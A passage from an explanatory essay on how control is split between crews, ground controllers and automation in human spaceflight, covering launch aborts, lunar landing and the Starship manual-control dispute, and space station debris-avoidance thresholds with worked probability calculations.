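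On July 29, 1985, nearly six minutes into the shuttle mission STS-51-F, a computer shut down one of Challenger's three main engines because temperature sensors falsely indicated that it was overheating. The shuttle could still reach a lower orbit on two engines. Then a sensor on a second engine began to give high readings. Losing that engine too could have forced an emergency landing across the Atlantic, or worse. In mission control, Jenny Howard, the engineer monitoring the engines, suspected that the sensors were wrong and recommended that the crew disable automatic engine shutdowns. The crew did so and reached orbit.

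In both cases people had evidence that the automation did not use. Schirra could feel that the rocket had not moved, and Howard could see apparent overheatings follow one another in a pattern that suggested bad sensors. Duplicate sensors protect less when they share a weakness, and Lo and colleagues found that such common causes typically account for most of the failure rate of duplicated equipment.

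These successes are a poor guide to how often people would be right. If Howard had been wrong, an overheating engine would have kept running with nothing to shut it down. The cases support giving the crew and the ground an override when they have separate evidence and a few seconds to use it, but not making every abort wait for human approval.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

An automatic system that aborts too readily could kill more people than it saves. A simple calculation shows how many false alarms would be too many. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real rocket:

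- **p = 1/200** is the chance of a failure that will kill the crew unless they abort.
- **s = 0.5** is the share of those failures in which a person would react in time.
- **a = 0.05** is the chance that an abort itself kills the crew.
- **f** is the share of flights on which the automatic system adds a false abort.

If only people can start an abort, the crew dies when nobody reacts in time, with probability p(1−s), or when the abort goes wrong, with probability psa. The total is about 0.26%, or 1 flight in 380. An automatic system that catches every failure reduces this to pa, or 1 in 4,000, but adds fa for its false alarms. It saves more lives than it costs when

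p(1−s)(1−a) > f·a

The left side is 0.2375%. Dividing by a gives 4.75%, so the automatic system remains safer for the crew unless it adds false aborts on more than about 1 flight in 21, which is 19 false aborts for each failure that people would have missed.

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends heavily on how quickly people can react. If they would act in time in 90% of failures, it falls to 0.95%. If they would always act in time, it falls to zero, which supports leaving slow failures to the crew. A riskier abort also lowers the tolerable rate. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, NASA required an escape system with a 99% chance of returning the crew safely in 1998, but dropped the number after later studies suggested it was probably not achievable. But leaving a healthy rocket is safer than leaving an exploding one. Lo and colleagues assumed that a crew could always get clear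 of a healthy SLS, which left only the capsule's own risks, such as a parachute failure. Using the same risk, a, for both kinds of abort therefore probably understates how many false alarms a crew could tolerate.

The formula counts only lives. Lo and colleagues estimate that an SLS flight could cost up to a billion dollars, and that aborting a mission that would have succeeded might endanger the whole program. Suppose managers consider losing a mission needlessly 5% as bad as losing a crew. The right side of the formula then becomes f(a + 0.05), and the tolerable rate halves to about 2.4%. People have to choose that 5%, and they do so implicitly when they set the limits, even if they never discuss it.

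The target for the Ares I limits, one false abort in a million flights, was far stricter than either result. The rocket's engineers did not necessarily put the mission above the crew. Lo and colleagues explain that raising a limit often delays the detection of a failure rather than preventing it. Where a failure develops slowly, the delay adds little danger for the crew, and the designer can avoid nearly all false alarms. Where the rocket could break up within a second or two, the same delay could be fatal, so the designer has to accept more false alarms. Lo and colleagues report that NASA was still debating the balance, and that it had not favoured crew safety so strongly as to create a large risk of unnecessary aborts.

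### Destroying a rocket with people on it

A rocket that strays towards a city endangers people who never agreed to the flight. If the Artemis II rocket had strayed, range officials on the ground would have sent the signal to destroy it. The only other American rocket to carry crews to orbit in 2026 was SpaceX's Falcon 9, which launches the Dragon capsule and uses an automated flight termination system instead. The system's computers track the rocket with satellite navigation and motion sensors, compare its path with boundaries that people approved before the flight, and destroy it if it goes outside them.

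An automated destruct system can act faster than an official, and it needs no radio command from the ground, so a fault like the one that threatened the Artemis II launch could not disable it. But it also lets a computer destroy a crewed rocket without anyone approving the decision at that moment. According to NASA, an abort and a delay must still come before the destruction, but each program decides whether the crew's escape begins when the destruct system arms or only when it receives the command to fire.

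A longer delay before destroying a stray rocket gives the capsule more distance from the explosion but lets the rocket fly further, which shifts risk from the crew to the public. Engineers can calculate both effects, and Lo and colleagues included the delay in their estimates of whether a crew would survive. People have to decide before launch how much risk to shift. The crew should not be able to veto the destruction once it is under way, because people on the ground would be harmed if the crew were wrong.

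## Who should land the spacecraft?

A computer should normally fly the landing, but the crew should be able to choose a different touchdown point or break off the descent. Software already brings capsules back to Earth almost unaided. Landing on the Moon is harder, because a lander may come down among boulders and slopes too small to show on a map. All six crews that landed there steered the last part of the descent themselves. NASA aims to make its next crewed landing there in 2028. NASA and SpaceX, which is building one of the two candidate landers, disagree about how much of that landing the crew should be able to fly.

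People make some landing decisions years ahead and others seconds before touchdown:

| Decision | Capsule returning to Earth | Apollo lunar module |
|---|---|---|
| When to come down | Managers on the ground | Planners on the ground, with a final "go" from mission control |
| Which area to aim for | Managers on the ground | Planners on the ground, before launch |
| Whether to divert from a hazard | Nobody, once the parachutes open | The commander |
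| How to control the descent | Software | Software, then the commander and software together |
| Whether to break off | Nobody, after the deorbit burn | The crew or mission control |

A capsule can't return to orbit after its deorbit burn, but a lunar lander can during most of its descent. Apollo's lunar module had a separate upper stage with its own engine, so the crew could leave a faulty descent engine behind. SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon each use the same engines to land and take off, so one fault could prevent both the landing and the return to orbit.

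### Landing on Earth

A returning capsule's weight is off-centre, which gives it a little lift as it falls through the air. Software steers by rolling the capsule to change the direction of the lift, then opens the parachutes, while the crew mostly monitors.

Two Mercury astronauts had to do part of the landing by hand. In May 1962 a faulty sensor upset the system that pointed Scott Carpenter's capsule. Carpenter lined it up manually, but it was about 25 degrees off to one side and the braking rockets fired about three seconds late. The capsule splashed down 250 miles (400 km) past its target. A year later Gordon Cooper's capsule lost its automatic controls. Cooper lined it up by eye, timed the braking rockets with a wristwatch and landed about 4 miles (7 km) from the recovery ship. Carpenter had fallen behind on the checklist, while Cooper had time to prepare and had John Glenn counting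 down over the radio.

The space shuttle was the exception to automated landing. It landed as a glider and had only one chance at the runway. Software flew most of the re-entry, and the commander usually took over a few minutes before touchdown, as the shuttle slowed below the speed of sound. A person was at the controls for all 133 touchdowns.

The shuttle had an automatic landing system, but NASA never let it finish a landing. In March 1982, on the third mission, it flew much of the final approach before Jack Lousma took over. The shuttle touched down fast, and its nose dropped, rose again and came down hard. Lousma had had little time to get a feel for the controls. The Soviet shuttle Buran landed automatically with nobody aboard in 1988, so the technology of the time could land a shuttle. NASA was reluctant more because the system might fail in the last few seconds, and the commander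 would then have to take over without a feel for the controls.

### Apollo 11's descent

On July 20, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin took about twelve and a half minutes to descend from 50,000 feet (15 km) to the surface of the Moon. For most of that time the computer steered and set the engine's thrust. Armstrong timed landmarks passing below and found they were coming up a few seconds early, which meant the module would land beyond its planned site.

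Just over five minutes into the descent, the computer displayed a 1202 alarm, which meant it had run out of room for new tasks. A radar that the crew would need only for the trip back was using up computing time because of an electrical mismatch. MIT's programmers had prepared for an overload by having the computer restart and resume its essential tasks first, so guidance continued.

Neither astronaut knew what the code meant. In Houston, Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, had to decide whether to continue. Jack Garman, an engineer supporting Bales, had a handwritten list of alarms and knew that this one was tolerable if it did not keep recurring. Garman had made the list because Bales had called a needless abort over a similar alarm in a rehearsal a few weeks earlier. Bales said "go", and the answer stayed the same when four more alarms followed in under five minutes.

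At about 7,500 feet (2,300 m), the computer tilted the module so that the crew could see ahead. The computer displayed a number, and Armstrong looked past that number on a scale etched on the window to see where the module would land. If he disliked the spot, he could nudge the hand controller to shift the computer's target by a fixed angle, which engineers called redesignation.

The alarms had kept Armstrong's eyes on the instruments. When he looked out, the module was heading for the edge of a large crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. He avoided them mainly by flying past the crater himself rather than by giving the computer a new landing site. At roughly 500 feet (150 m), he took over the steering, brought the module nearly upright to keep its forward speed, and flew over the boulders to smoother ground.

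The landing was only partly manual. When Armstrong tilted the hand controller, the computer calculated which thrusters to fire and held the module at the new angle. He used a separate switch to raise or lower the rate of descent by one foot per second per click, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. Aldrin read out height and speed from the computer's display. According to NASA's later analysis, they landed with fuel for about 45 more seconds of flight.

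Armstrong made the decision that saved the landing, because the computer could not detect boulders. But the computer kept the module stable while he chose where to go, and Bales and Garman judged the alarms from the ground because they knew the software better than the crew did. Without them, Armstrong and Aldrin might have aborted a descent that was safe to continue.

### What six landings can prove

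Every later Apollo commander also used the semi-manual mode for the final descent. The commanders trained to take over and expected to do so, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an essay critical of Starship, overstates the case when it describes manual control as a backup that the crews "had to" engage on all six landings.

On Apollo 12, Pete Conrad moved the computer's landing target several times before taking over, and landed about 160 metres from a robotic probe that NASA wanted the crew to visit. He could land this close because controllers had sent the computer a correction during the descent for how far off course the spacecraft was.

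The Apollo 14 crew had to deal with two faults to land. A faulty switch was sending false abort signals, so a programmer at MIT wrote a workaround and the astronauts typed it in before the descent. Then the landing radar failed to lock on to the surface, and the rules required an abort without it. At Houston's suggestion, the crew switched the radar's circuit breaker off and on, and the radar began to work.

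Apollo 15 came close to a bad landing. Dust blown up by the engine hid the surface for about the last 60 feet (18 m) of the descent, and David Scott landed the module across the rim of a small crater, tilted by about 11 degrees. NASA's tilt limit for the new landers is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*.

Six successes in six attempts is a good record but weak statistical evidence. If each landing had a chance q of failing, the chance of six successes in a row would be (1 − q)⁶. That stays above 5% until q reaches about 39%, so the record alone cannot rule out a fairly dangerous method. No Apollo crew let the computer land by itself, so we also can't compare the crews' record with the computer's, though the computer would probably have put Apollo 11 down among the boulders.

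Automated landing also lacks a long enough flight record to show that it is safe. NASA's limit on the chance of losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40, Spaceflight Now reports. Showing a failure rate that low with 95% confidence from flights alone would take 119 landings in a row without a failure. No one will fly that many before putting people aboard, so engineers have to rely on simulations, component tests and evidence from other landers.

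### Robotic landings since 2019

Uncrewed landers provide the only modern evidence from the Moon itself. The table covers their landing attempts from January 2019 to June 2025. Its last column is a judgment about whether a trained pilot on board, with a window and working controls, could have prevented the failure.

| Date | Lander | Result | What went wrong | Could a pilot have saved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
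| Jan 2019 | Chang'e 4 (China) | Landed | – | – |
| Apr 2019 | Beresheet (Israel) | Crashed | A motion sensor failed, and a command to restart it shut down the engine | Possibly, by restarting the engine sooner |
| Sep 2019 | Vikram (India) | Crashed | The engines pushed harder than expected, and software limits slowed the correction | Possibly, by giving up the planned site |
| Dec 2020 | Chang'e 5 (China) | Landed | – | – |
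| Apr 2023 | Hakuto-R (Japan) | Crashed | Software rejected a correct height reading and hovered 5 km up until the fuel ran out | Very likely |
| Aug 2023 | Luna 25 (Russia) | Crashed before the descent | An engine burn lasted 127 seconds instead of 84 | Very likely, with a clock and an off switch |
| Aug 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 (India) | Landed | – | – |
| Jan 2024 | SLIM (Japan) | Landed on its nose | One of two engines lost its nozzle about 50 metres up | Probably not |
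| Feb 2024 | Odysseus (US) | Tipped over | A safety switch left on before launch disabled its laser rangefinders | Probably |
| Jun 2024 | Chang'e 6 (China) | Landed | – | – |
| Mar 2025 | Blue Ghost (US) | Landed | – | – |
| Mar 2025 | Athena (US) | Tipped over in a crater | Height readings were noisy, and long shadows confused its navigation | Possibly, but the shadows would mislead a pilot too |
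| Jun 2025 | Resilience (Japan) | Crashed | Its rangefinder gave usable readings too late | Possibly, with another measure of height |

Five of the 13 landers came down upright and intact. Problems with measuring height caused or contributed to four of the eight failures, and a pilot who could see the ground would have had an independent check. In the clearest example, Hakuto-R had just flown over the rim of a deep crater when its software wrongly registered that it had reached the surface. Anyone looking out of a window would have seen that the ground was still kilometres below.

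A second working altimeter might have saved several of the same landers and would have cost much less than a crew. Most of the failed landers were small, cheap craft with few backup systems, and a crewed lander would carry more. It is also easier to imagine a pilot fixing a fault after investigators have explained it. When Beresheet's controllers intervened, their command started the chain of events that shut down its engine.

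Armstrong took over the landing in 1969 because the computer could not see boulders, but computers now can. China's landers pause about 100 metres up, scan the ground and pick a clear spot. Blue Ghost also moved its landing point to avoid hazards. Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls this the first completely successful commercial Moon landing. However, all of these landers were smaller than Starship.

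### Choosing a site together

If the computer can detect hazards, it can propose safe sites and leave the choice to the crew. At Georgia Tech, Zarrin Chua, Karen Feigh and colleagues studied how an astronaut and a computer might share this choice. They divided it into smaller tasks, such as recognising the terrain and comparing possible sites, because the time each takes matters during descent.

A person's thinking time costs fuel. To hover on the Moon, a lander must cancel gravity of 1.62 metres per second every second. The share of its mass that it burns in t seconds is

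1 − exp(−1.62t / v)

where v is the speed of the engine's exhaust in metres per second. For a methane engine with v of about 3,500, a pilot who hovers for 20 seconds to choose a site uses up 0.9% of the lander's mass. The crew can avoid most of that cost by choosing while the lander is still descending, but only if the computer finds the hazards early enough.

Laser scanners measure slopes better than the eye, as Apollo 15's tilted landing suggests, but the crew may have better reasons than the computer for preferring one safe site to another. They might accept a longer walk to their study site in return for flatter ground, or notice something beside a site that the scanner was not built to recognise. The computer should therefore rule out sites that are too steep and suggest the best of the rest, and the crew should be free to choose another site, even one not on the computer's list.

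### What happens when a pilot takes over

Taking over from a computer is difficult for a pilot. Hainley, Duda, Oman and Natapoff tested this in *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013). In a stationary lunar landing simulator, the autopilot flew the first part of the approach, and then participants switched to manual modes that gave them different amounts of control over the steering. The researchers measured how well participants flew, how quickly they responded to a side task and how well they kept track of readings such as height and fuel. After the switch, workload rose and situation awareness fell, and both effects were larger when participants had more to control by hand.

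Pilots also depend on a computer's help after they take over. In *Effects of Control Power and Guidance Cues on Lunar Lander Handling Qualities*, Karl Bilimoria of NASA had pilots fly precise landings in a large moving simulator. He varied the strength of the thrusters and whether the display showed the pilots how to steer. The pilots rated the lander much easier to fly with the steering cues. A manual landing with cues still relies on the guidance system, so it gives less protection if that system has failed.

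Simulators leave out much of what a crew would face, including real danger and days of weightlessness before landing. Those conditions would probably make it harder for the crew to take control suddenly, so the experiments may understate the problem.

These findings support the semi-manual mode that Armstrong used, in which the pilot chooses where to go and the computer keeps the lander steady. They also support an early takeover, because a commander who starts steering at 50 feet instead of 500 has almost no time to settle in.

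The safety of a manual option also depends on how often the crew uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer loses 2% of landings, a person steering by hand loses 3%, and a crew watching the computer can rescue a quarter of the landings it would have lost. Those rescues reduce the losses from 2% to 1.5%. But each needless takeover replaces a landing that would have succeeded with one that has a 3% chance of disaster, so the manual option makes the crew safer only if they take over needlessly on fewer than 1 flight in 6. If they flew every landing by hand, as the Apollo commanders did, they would be less safe than if the computer flew them all. The Apollo commanders had a better reason to take over, because their computer could not detect boulders and would probably have lost far more than 2% of landings.

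### The dispute over Starship

SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander for Artemis, NASA's program to return people to the Moon. The main public account of the dispute over manual control is *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004, March 2026), a report by the agency's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's approach to landing meets the intent of the manual control requirement. SpaceX has acknowledged the requirement and committed to meeting it, according to *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026). So they seem to disagree about what counts as manual control. A screen that only let the crew approve the computer's landing site or choose another from its list would not meet NASA's minimum.

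NASA's tracking of the issue showed "a worsening trend", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The inspector general worried most about timing. At a critical design review, NASA and the company check that a design is ready to build, and changes after that are slow and expensive. The inspector general warned that without an agreement before the review, the design "may lock in automation as the only available landing method", or SpaceX might have to make major changes late in development. The inspector general thought this made SpaceX more likely to request a waiver to protect its schedule.

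NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* reports that in May NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about the crew's ability to override the automation during descent. According to New Space Economy, the audit gives August 2026 as the expected date for SpaceX's review.

The question of who should land matters in practice because the terrain is difficult. Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, and some craters and rocks are as much as 65 feet (20 m) across. Starship is 171 feet (52 m) tall, compared with 23 feet (7 m) for Apollo's lander. According to Moon Monday's *What is pending for SpaceX Starship to be a Moonship*, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called the physics of landing something six times as tall as it is wide on such ground "questionable at best".

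A rough calculation shows why. A lander standing on a slope topples when its centre of mass passes beyond its downhill feet, which happens at an angle θ given by

tan θ = b / h

where b is half the width of its base and h is the height of its centre of mass. If Starship's base were no wider than its hull, b would be about a twelfth of its total height. With a centre of mass a third of the way up, tan θ is 1/4 and the lander topples at 14 degrees. Legs that spread wider would raise that angle, and any sideways motion at touchdown would lower it.

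These numbers support arguments for both automation and crew control. Keeping a tall lander upright requires accurate measurements of slope and sideways speed, and a computer is better at both. But an error would be disastrous, as NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* confirms that NASA would have no way to rescue astronauts stranded on the surface. A crew that could see the lander drifting towards a slope would want to be able to intervene.

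The crew's view of the ground is another difficulty. Creech's *NASA's Human Landing System* describes Starship's crew compartment as being at the top of the vehicle and Blue Moon's at the bottom. From more than 100 feet up, Starship's crew would depend on cameras to see the ground. If those cameras fed the same computer that flew the landing, one fault could mislead the automation and also cut off the view the crew needs to check it. The crew's view should therefore not depend on the guidance computer.

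### Why the Crew Dragon waiver is a poor precedent

SpaceX and NASA had a similar argument earlier over Crew Dragon's controls. SpaceX originally wanted only touchscreens, with few flight commands for the astronauts, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped negotiate a compromise that let crews fly the capsule by touchscreen, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026).

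NASA also gave Crew Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement. The capsule still had some manual control, and Doug Hurley steered it by touchscreen during its first crewed flight in 2020. By then SpaceX had flown the cargo version to the station and back many times over several years with no one at the controls, so NASA could judge the automation by its record.

The inspector general pointed out that Starship "will not have the same level of proven flight heritage" on the Moon. SpaceX must first make a single uncrewed landing there. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the test vehicle can leave out the life support system, airlocks and elevator, so it would not weigh the same as the one that carries people. It must lift off again but need not reach orbit, so even a perfect demonstration would leave some of the crew's flight untested.

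Dragon's landing is also easier than a lunar landing. The capsule descends under parachutes to open water, where there are no boulders and recovery ships are waiting. A waiver for Dragon is therefore weak evidence about the danger of an automated landing on a slope at the lunar south pole.

When several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the station in June 2024, the crew's ability to fly by hand helped them cope, as Tribou notes. The waiver could put that kind of manual control at risk. Starliner's crew was docking and could stop and wait while controllers restored the thrusters, but a lander short of fuel near the surface cannot wait. The inspector general recommended that NASA review the findings behind Dragon's waiver for lessons about the landers, and NASA agreed.

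### The case for relying on automation

SpaceX's public statements emphasise the landing system's technology. A progress list carried by Texas Border Business includes tests of the software, sensors and radar that Starship will use to "locate and safely descend to a precise landing site on the Moon". In October 2025, SpaceX proposed a simpler mission plan that it believed would get astronauts to the Moon sooner while "improving crew safety", according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX defends Starship lunar lander as it works on simplified approach*. SpaceX does not argue in either statement that the crew should have less control.

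SpaceX's record supports automated landing. Its Falcon 9 boosters have landed upright under computer control hundreds of times with little fuel to spare, and no person could fly them as precisely. Starship's engines and landing manoeuvres draw on that experience. A manual mode also adds risks. The crew could switch to it by mistake or take over from a computer that was working well, and engineers must design and test it as thoroughly as everything else.

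Falcon boosters land on flat, prepared surfaces using satellite navigation. They crashed repeatedly, with nobody aboard, before they became reliable. Their success shows that a computer can control a large rocket's descent. It is much weaker evidence that a computer will choose the right patch of unprepared ground, which is the decision where manual control matters most.

NASA could make the landing easier for both the crew and the computer by choosing a different site. It was considering a first landing nearer the equator, where the terrain is gentler and communications are better, according to Moon Monday. Planners on the ground would choose the site long before the flight, and their choice might protect the crew more than any improvement to the controls.

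### Testing the crew's part

Blue Origin had not made the key decisions about Blue Moon's manual controls when the inspector general's report came out. It therefore had more freedom than SpaceX to fit the crew's role into the design, but its design review was due in the summer of 2026. In October, NASA said it would choose between the landers only when testing made the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. NASA could include the crew's controls in that comparison.

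The planned flights will provide little evidence about manual landings. An uncrewed landing tests the automation but not the crew's ability to take over from it. Artemis III, due to practise docking in Earth orbit in 2027, will not help much either, because its astronauts will not enter Starship, jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won't fly?* reports. The evidence will have to come mostly from simulators, which are only as good as the design they copy. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, worried that delays to Starship would leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on its controls, according to The Space Review.

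Moon Monday reports that Chinese astronauts have already been practising in a simulator of their lander, Lanyue, which lets them override the automatic touchdown, and that engineers are using their feedback to improve the design. NASA and Blue Origin have built a full-size mock-up of Blue Moon's cabin and plan to develop it for mission simulations. For both American landers, the most useful trials would give crews realistic faults, including false alarms, and count how often the crews' interventions prevented a bad landing and how often they caused one.

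## Who should decide when to dodge debris?

Controllers on the ground should continue to decide whether to move a crewed station out of the way of debris. They usually have a day or more to decide, and a badly timed burn can endanger a spacewalk or disrupt a docking. A computer should make the burn alone only when a warning comes too late for people to act, and only within limits the controllers have set beforehand. Uncrewed satellites are different because they can move too often for people to approve each maneuver. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, for example, together dodge other objects more than a thousand times a day.

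### From a warning to a burn

On a Sunday in November 2024, the agencies that run the International Space Station learned that a fragment of a dead American weather satellite might come too close. They monitored it for two days, and on Tuesday afternoon a docked Russian cargo craft fired its thrusters for 5 minutes and 31 seconds to raise the station's orbit. Without the burn, the fragment could have come within about 2.5 miles (4 km) of the station, according to NPR's *The International Space Station adjusts its orbit to avoid space debris* (2024).

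Several teams share the decisions in an alert of this kind:

| Time before the pass | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | Screening of tracked objects turns up a conjunction, a predicted close approach | US military analysts, who alert NASA if the predicted miss is small enough |
| 3 days to a few hours | New tracking refines the probability of collision | NASA's trajectory group in Houston, which judges whether the data are good enough to act on |
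| More than 28 hours for a custom burn, a few hours for a ready-made one | Teams choose a burn and check it | The flight director in Houston, in agreement with Moscow and the other partners |
| One to several hours | The engines fire | Controllers on the ground, who can cancel almost until ignition |
| The last few minutes | The crew shelters if a burn was not possible | Mission control, following the flight rules |

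The three-day figure comes from the National Research Council's *Limiting Future Collision Risk to Spacecraft* (2011), which warned that three days left operators little time to get better tracking, decide and plan a burn. Howorth, who headed the Houston trajectory group, described the station's side of the process in *Human Spaceflight Conjunction Operations* (2011). Planning took more than 28 hours, partly because Houston and Moscow had to coordinate and because different docked craft supplied the engines at different times. The station's first attempt to dodge debris, in June 1999, failed after errors by everyone involved, and Russian controllers have since tested their commands before each burn.

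Since 2014 the station has had a faster option, a burn that engineers work out in advance. The European Space Agency carried out the first one with a docked cargo craft. The burn changed the station's speed by 0.5 metres per second about two and a half hours before the debris arrived, according to Jean-Michel Bois, who led the agency's mission team. Such a small push works because its effect grows with time. After a time t, the station is roughly 3Δv·t from where it would have been along its orbit, where Δv is the change in speed. Here the distance was more than 10 km.

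Waiting therefore has a cost. Tracking improves as the pass gets closer, but the same burn moves the station less.

### What the thresholds trade off

NASA's flight rules set two limits on collision probability, which controllers call yellow and red. Above the yellow limit of 1 in 100,000, the station moves unless this would significantly harm mission objectives. Above the red limit of 1 in 10,000, it moves unless the burn would add to the crew's risk. Brewminate's *Space debris and human spacecraft* reprints NASA's wording. NASA gave the same red limit in 2022, according to Inverse's *ISS vs. Space junk*. In a July 2026 filing, SpaceX (2026) called 1 in 10,000 the industry standard.

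A threshold is a trade-off in numerical form. If a collision would cost L and a burn would cost C, moving makes sense when

Pc × L > C, or Pc > C / L

where Pc is the probability of collision. A cheap burn justifies a low threshold, and an expensive one justifies a higher threshold. NASA's rules simplify this by limiting which costs can count. Between yellow and red, managers may leave the station where it is to protect an important docking or experiment. Above red they may not, and only another danger to the crew can outweigh the collision risk. The rules therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for the sake of a major mission objective, but no more.

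The exception for crew safety still requires judgment. Suppose one impact in three would kill someone on board. A collision probability of 1 in 10,000 then means a 1 in 30,000 chance of a death, and a burn that posed a greater risk to two spacewalkers would be a mistake. In March 2009, a red-level conjunction was expected during a spacewalk. Controllers moved the station early by having a docked shuttle hold a particular attitude, so they did not have to choose between the two risks.

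The limits also apply to each pass separately, although the same object can return on orbit after orbit. In April 2011, one fragment made more than 40 close passes. Four consecutive passes had collision probabilities between about 0.8 and 1.4 in 10,000, two above the red limit and two just below it. These add up to about 4 in 10,000, but the sum is only a rough guide to the combined risk because the same tracking error affects every pass. Howorth listed repeated close passes as an unsolved problem.

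The station made its 41st avoidance manoeuvre since 1999 on April 30, 2025, to avoid a piece of a Chinese rocket, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). New Space Economy still gave the total as 41 in April 2026. The average is about 1.6 a year, but a NASA spokesperson told Inverse that the station moved nine times in 2014 and 2015 and then not at all until 2020.

### How to calculate the probability of collision

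Two objects in low orbit typically meet at about 10 km per second. The encounter lasts about a quarter of a second, so their relative path is almost a straight line. Analysts can therefore ignore the direction of travel and work on a plane at right angles to it. The station is a circle on that plane, and the debris is a dot. Tracking is imperfect, so the dot could be anywhere in an area around its predicted position.

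If the cloud follows a bell curve in both directions and is large compared with the station, the probability of collision is the density of the cloud at the station multiplied by the area of the circle, πR². This simplifies to

Pc ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp[−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²)]

where:

- R is the combined radius of the two objects
- x and y are the predicted miss distances along the two axes of the plane
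- σx and σy are the standard deviations of the miss distances along those axes, combining the uncertainty in both objects' positions.

Howorth used a radius, R, of 60 metres for the station, which measures 140 metres between the farthest points of its solar arrays. A circle of that radius has about five times the station's area, so the result is conservative.

Suppose x is 1,000 metres, y is 600 metres, σx is 1,000 metres and σy is 200 metres. The first part of the formula is then 0.009 and the exponent is −5, which gives a Pc of about 6 in 100,000, above the yellow threshold but below the red one.

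Distance alone is a poor guide to danger because the uncertainty in a fragment's position usually differs so much between directions. Trackers tend to know a fragment's height better than its timing. In Howorth's table of the April 2011 passes, one pass at 1.4 km had almost no chance of collision, while a later one at 40 km had a 1.4 in 10,000 chance. The heights differed by about 800 metres on the first pass and only 300 metres on the second.

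### Why poor tracking can make danger look small

If tracking is three times less precise in the example above, Pc rises to about 6 in 10,000, well above the red threshold. If it is thirty times less precise, Pc falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the station might not move. The predicted miss distance is the same in all three cases. At first, more of the cloud reaches the station as it widens, which raises the probability. Then the cloud spreads so thin that little of it lies over the station, and the probability falls, which analysts call dilution.

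With the worst of these tracking data, even a predicted direct hit, with x and y both zero, would give a Pc of only 1 in 100,000. No prediction could reach the red limit, so a Pc below red would not indicate whether the debris was on course to hit. The low Pc may still be accurate, since most objects with such uncertain positions will miss, but the right response is to ask for more tracking. Analysts can also calculate the highest Pc that any amount of uncertainty could produce for the same predicted miss. Here it is about 7 in 10,000, which would show that the case needs attention.

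The opposite error, too much confidence in the tracking, can be worse. In the first example, if analysts believed the uncertainties were half their true size, the formula would give a collision probability of less than 1 in 10 billion instead of 6 in 100,000. The National Research Council found that the uncertainties the US military supplied were usually too small. A factor-of-two error in them could change the probability at least a hundredfold near the levels where operators decide whether to move. The bell curve may also be inaccurate for predictions more than two or three days ahead.

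Satellites have collided after unremarkable predictions. On February 10, 2009, the communications company Iridium received a forecast that one of its satellites would pass 584 metres from a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251. That pass was not among the closest predicted for the company's satellites that week. The two satellites collided and produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

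### Sheltering after a late warning

A month later, a late correction to tracking data left the station's crew no time to dodge a piece of debris. The debris, a weight on a metre-long cable left over from a 1993 satellite launch, weighed less than a kilogram. Bergin, in *RED threshold late notice conjunction threat misses ISS*, reconstructed the alert from internal NASA memos.

The first notice came 42 hours before the pass and rated the threat a low concern. The object dipped to an altitude of 154 km on each orbit, and the trackers had been modelling the pressure of sunlight on it in a way that did not suit such a low orbit. When they corrected this, the predicted miss distance shrank. They then found another processing error, and the threat rating rose to "medium". By then, the deadline for deciding on a burn had passed.

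On the morning of March 12, the calculated probability of a collision was 2.3 in 10,000, more than twice the red limit. NASA classed it as invalid because the object's predicted position along its path was changing too much between updates. NASA requires stable data to avoid unnecessary burns. The risk could still have been high, and mission control told Mike Fincke, Yury Lonchakov and Sandra Magnus to get into their Soyuz capsule before the pass. The debris missed, and they went back to work.

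Sheltering puts the crew in the craft that can take them home if the station starts losing air, though it doesn't prevent a collision. It interrupts work for perhaps an hour, so it makes sense even when the evidence is too weak to justify a burn. Crews had sheltered from debris three times in the station's first 15 years, according to SatNews' *NASA’s Orbital Debris News…Dodging Deadly Debris = Duck + Cover* (2014). Payload reported that three people boarded a Soyuz and four boarded a Dragon in November 2021, after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test. NASA uses the same precaution for other dangers. In June 2026, it sent five people into a Dragon while cosmonauts tried to repair an air leak, according to *Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon* (Wall, 2026).

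The plan depends on an intact return craft, and debris can damage that too, as it did China's Shenzhou-20 in 2025.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold prevents more collisions but requires more burns. Foster (2001), in *The analytic basis for debris avoidance operations for the International Space Station*, showed how to estimate both effects from the amount of debris crossing the station's orbit and the range of uncertainties in its tracked positions. For any threshold, the method gives the number of burns a year and the fraction of the original risk that remains. Howorth plotted a curve of this trade-off as an example of how NASA chose the station's limits.

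A simplified version treats every pass as equally uncertain. If F is the number of tracked objects crossing each square kilometre in a year, T is the threshold and P₀ is the probability for a predicted direct hit, R²/(2σxσy), then

burns per year = 2πσxσy · F · ln(P₀/T)

share of risk remaining = T/P₀

as long as T is below P₀. If it is not, the station never moves and all the risk remains. The table uses Howorth's example of 0.3 objects per square kilometre a year. "Good tracking" means the 1,000 and 200 metres of the earlier example, and "poor tracking" means three times as much uncertainty.

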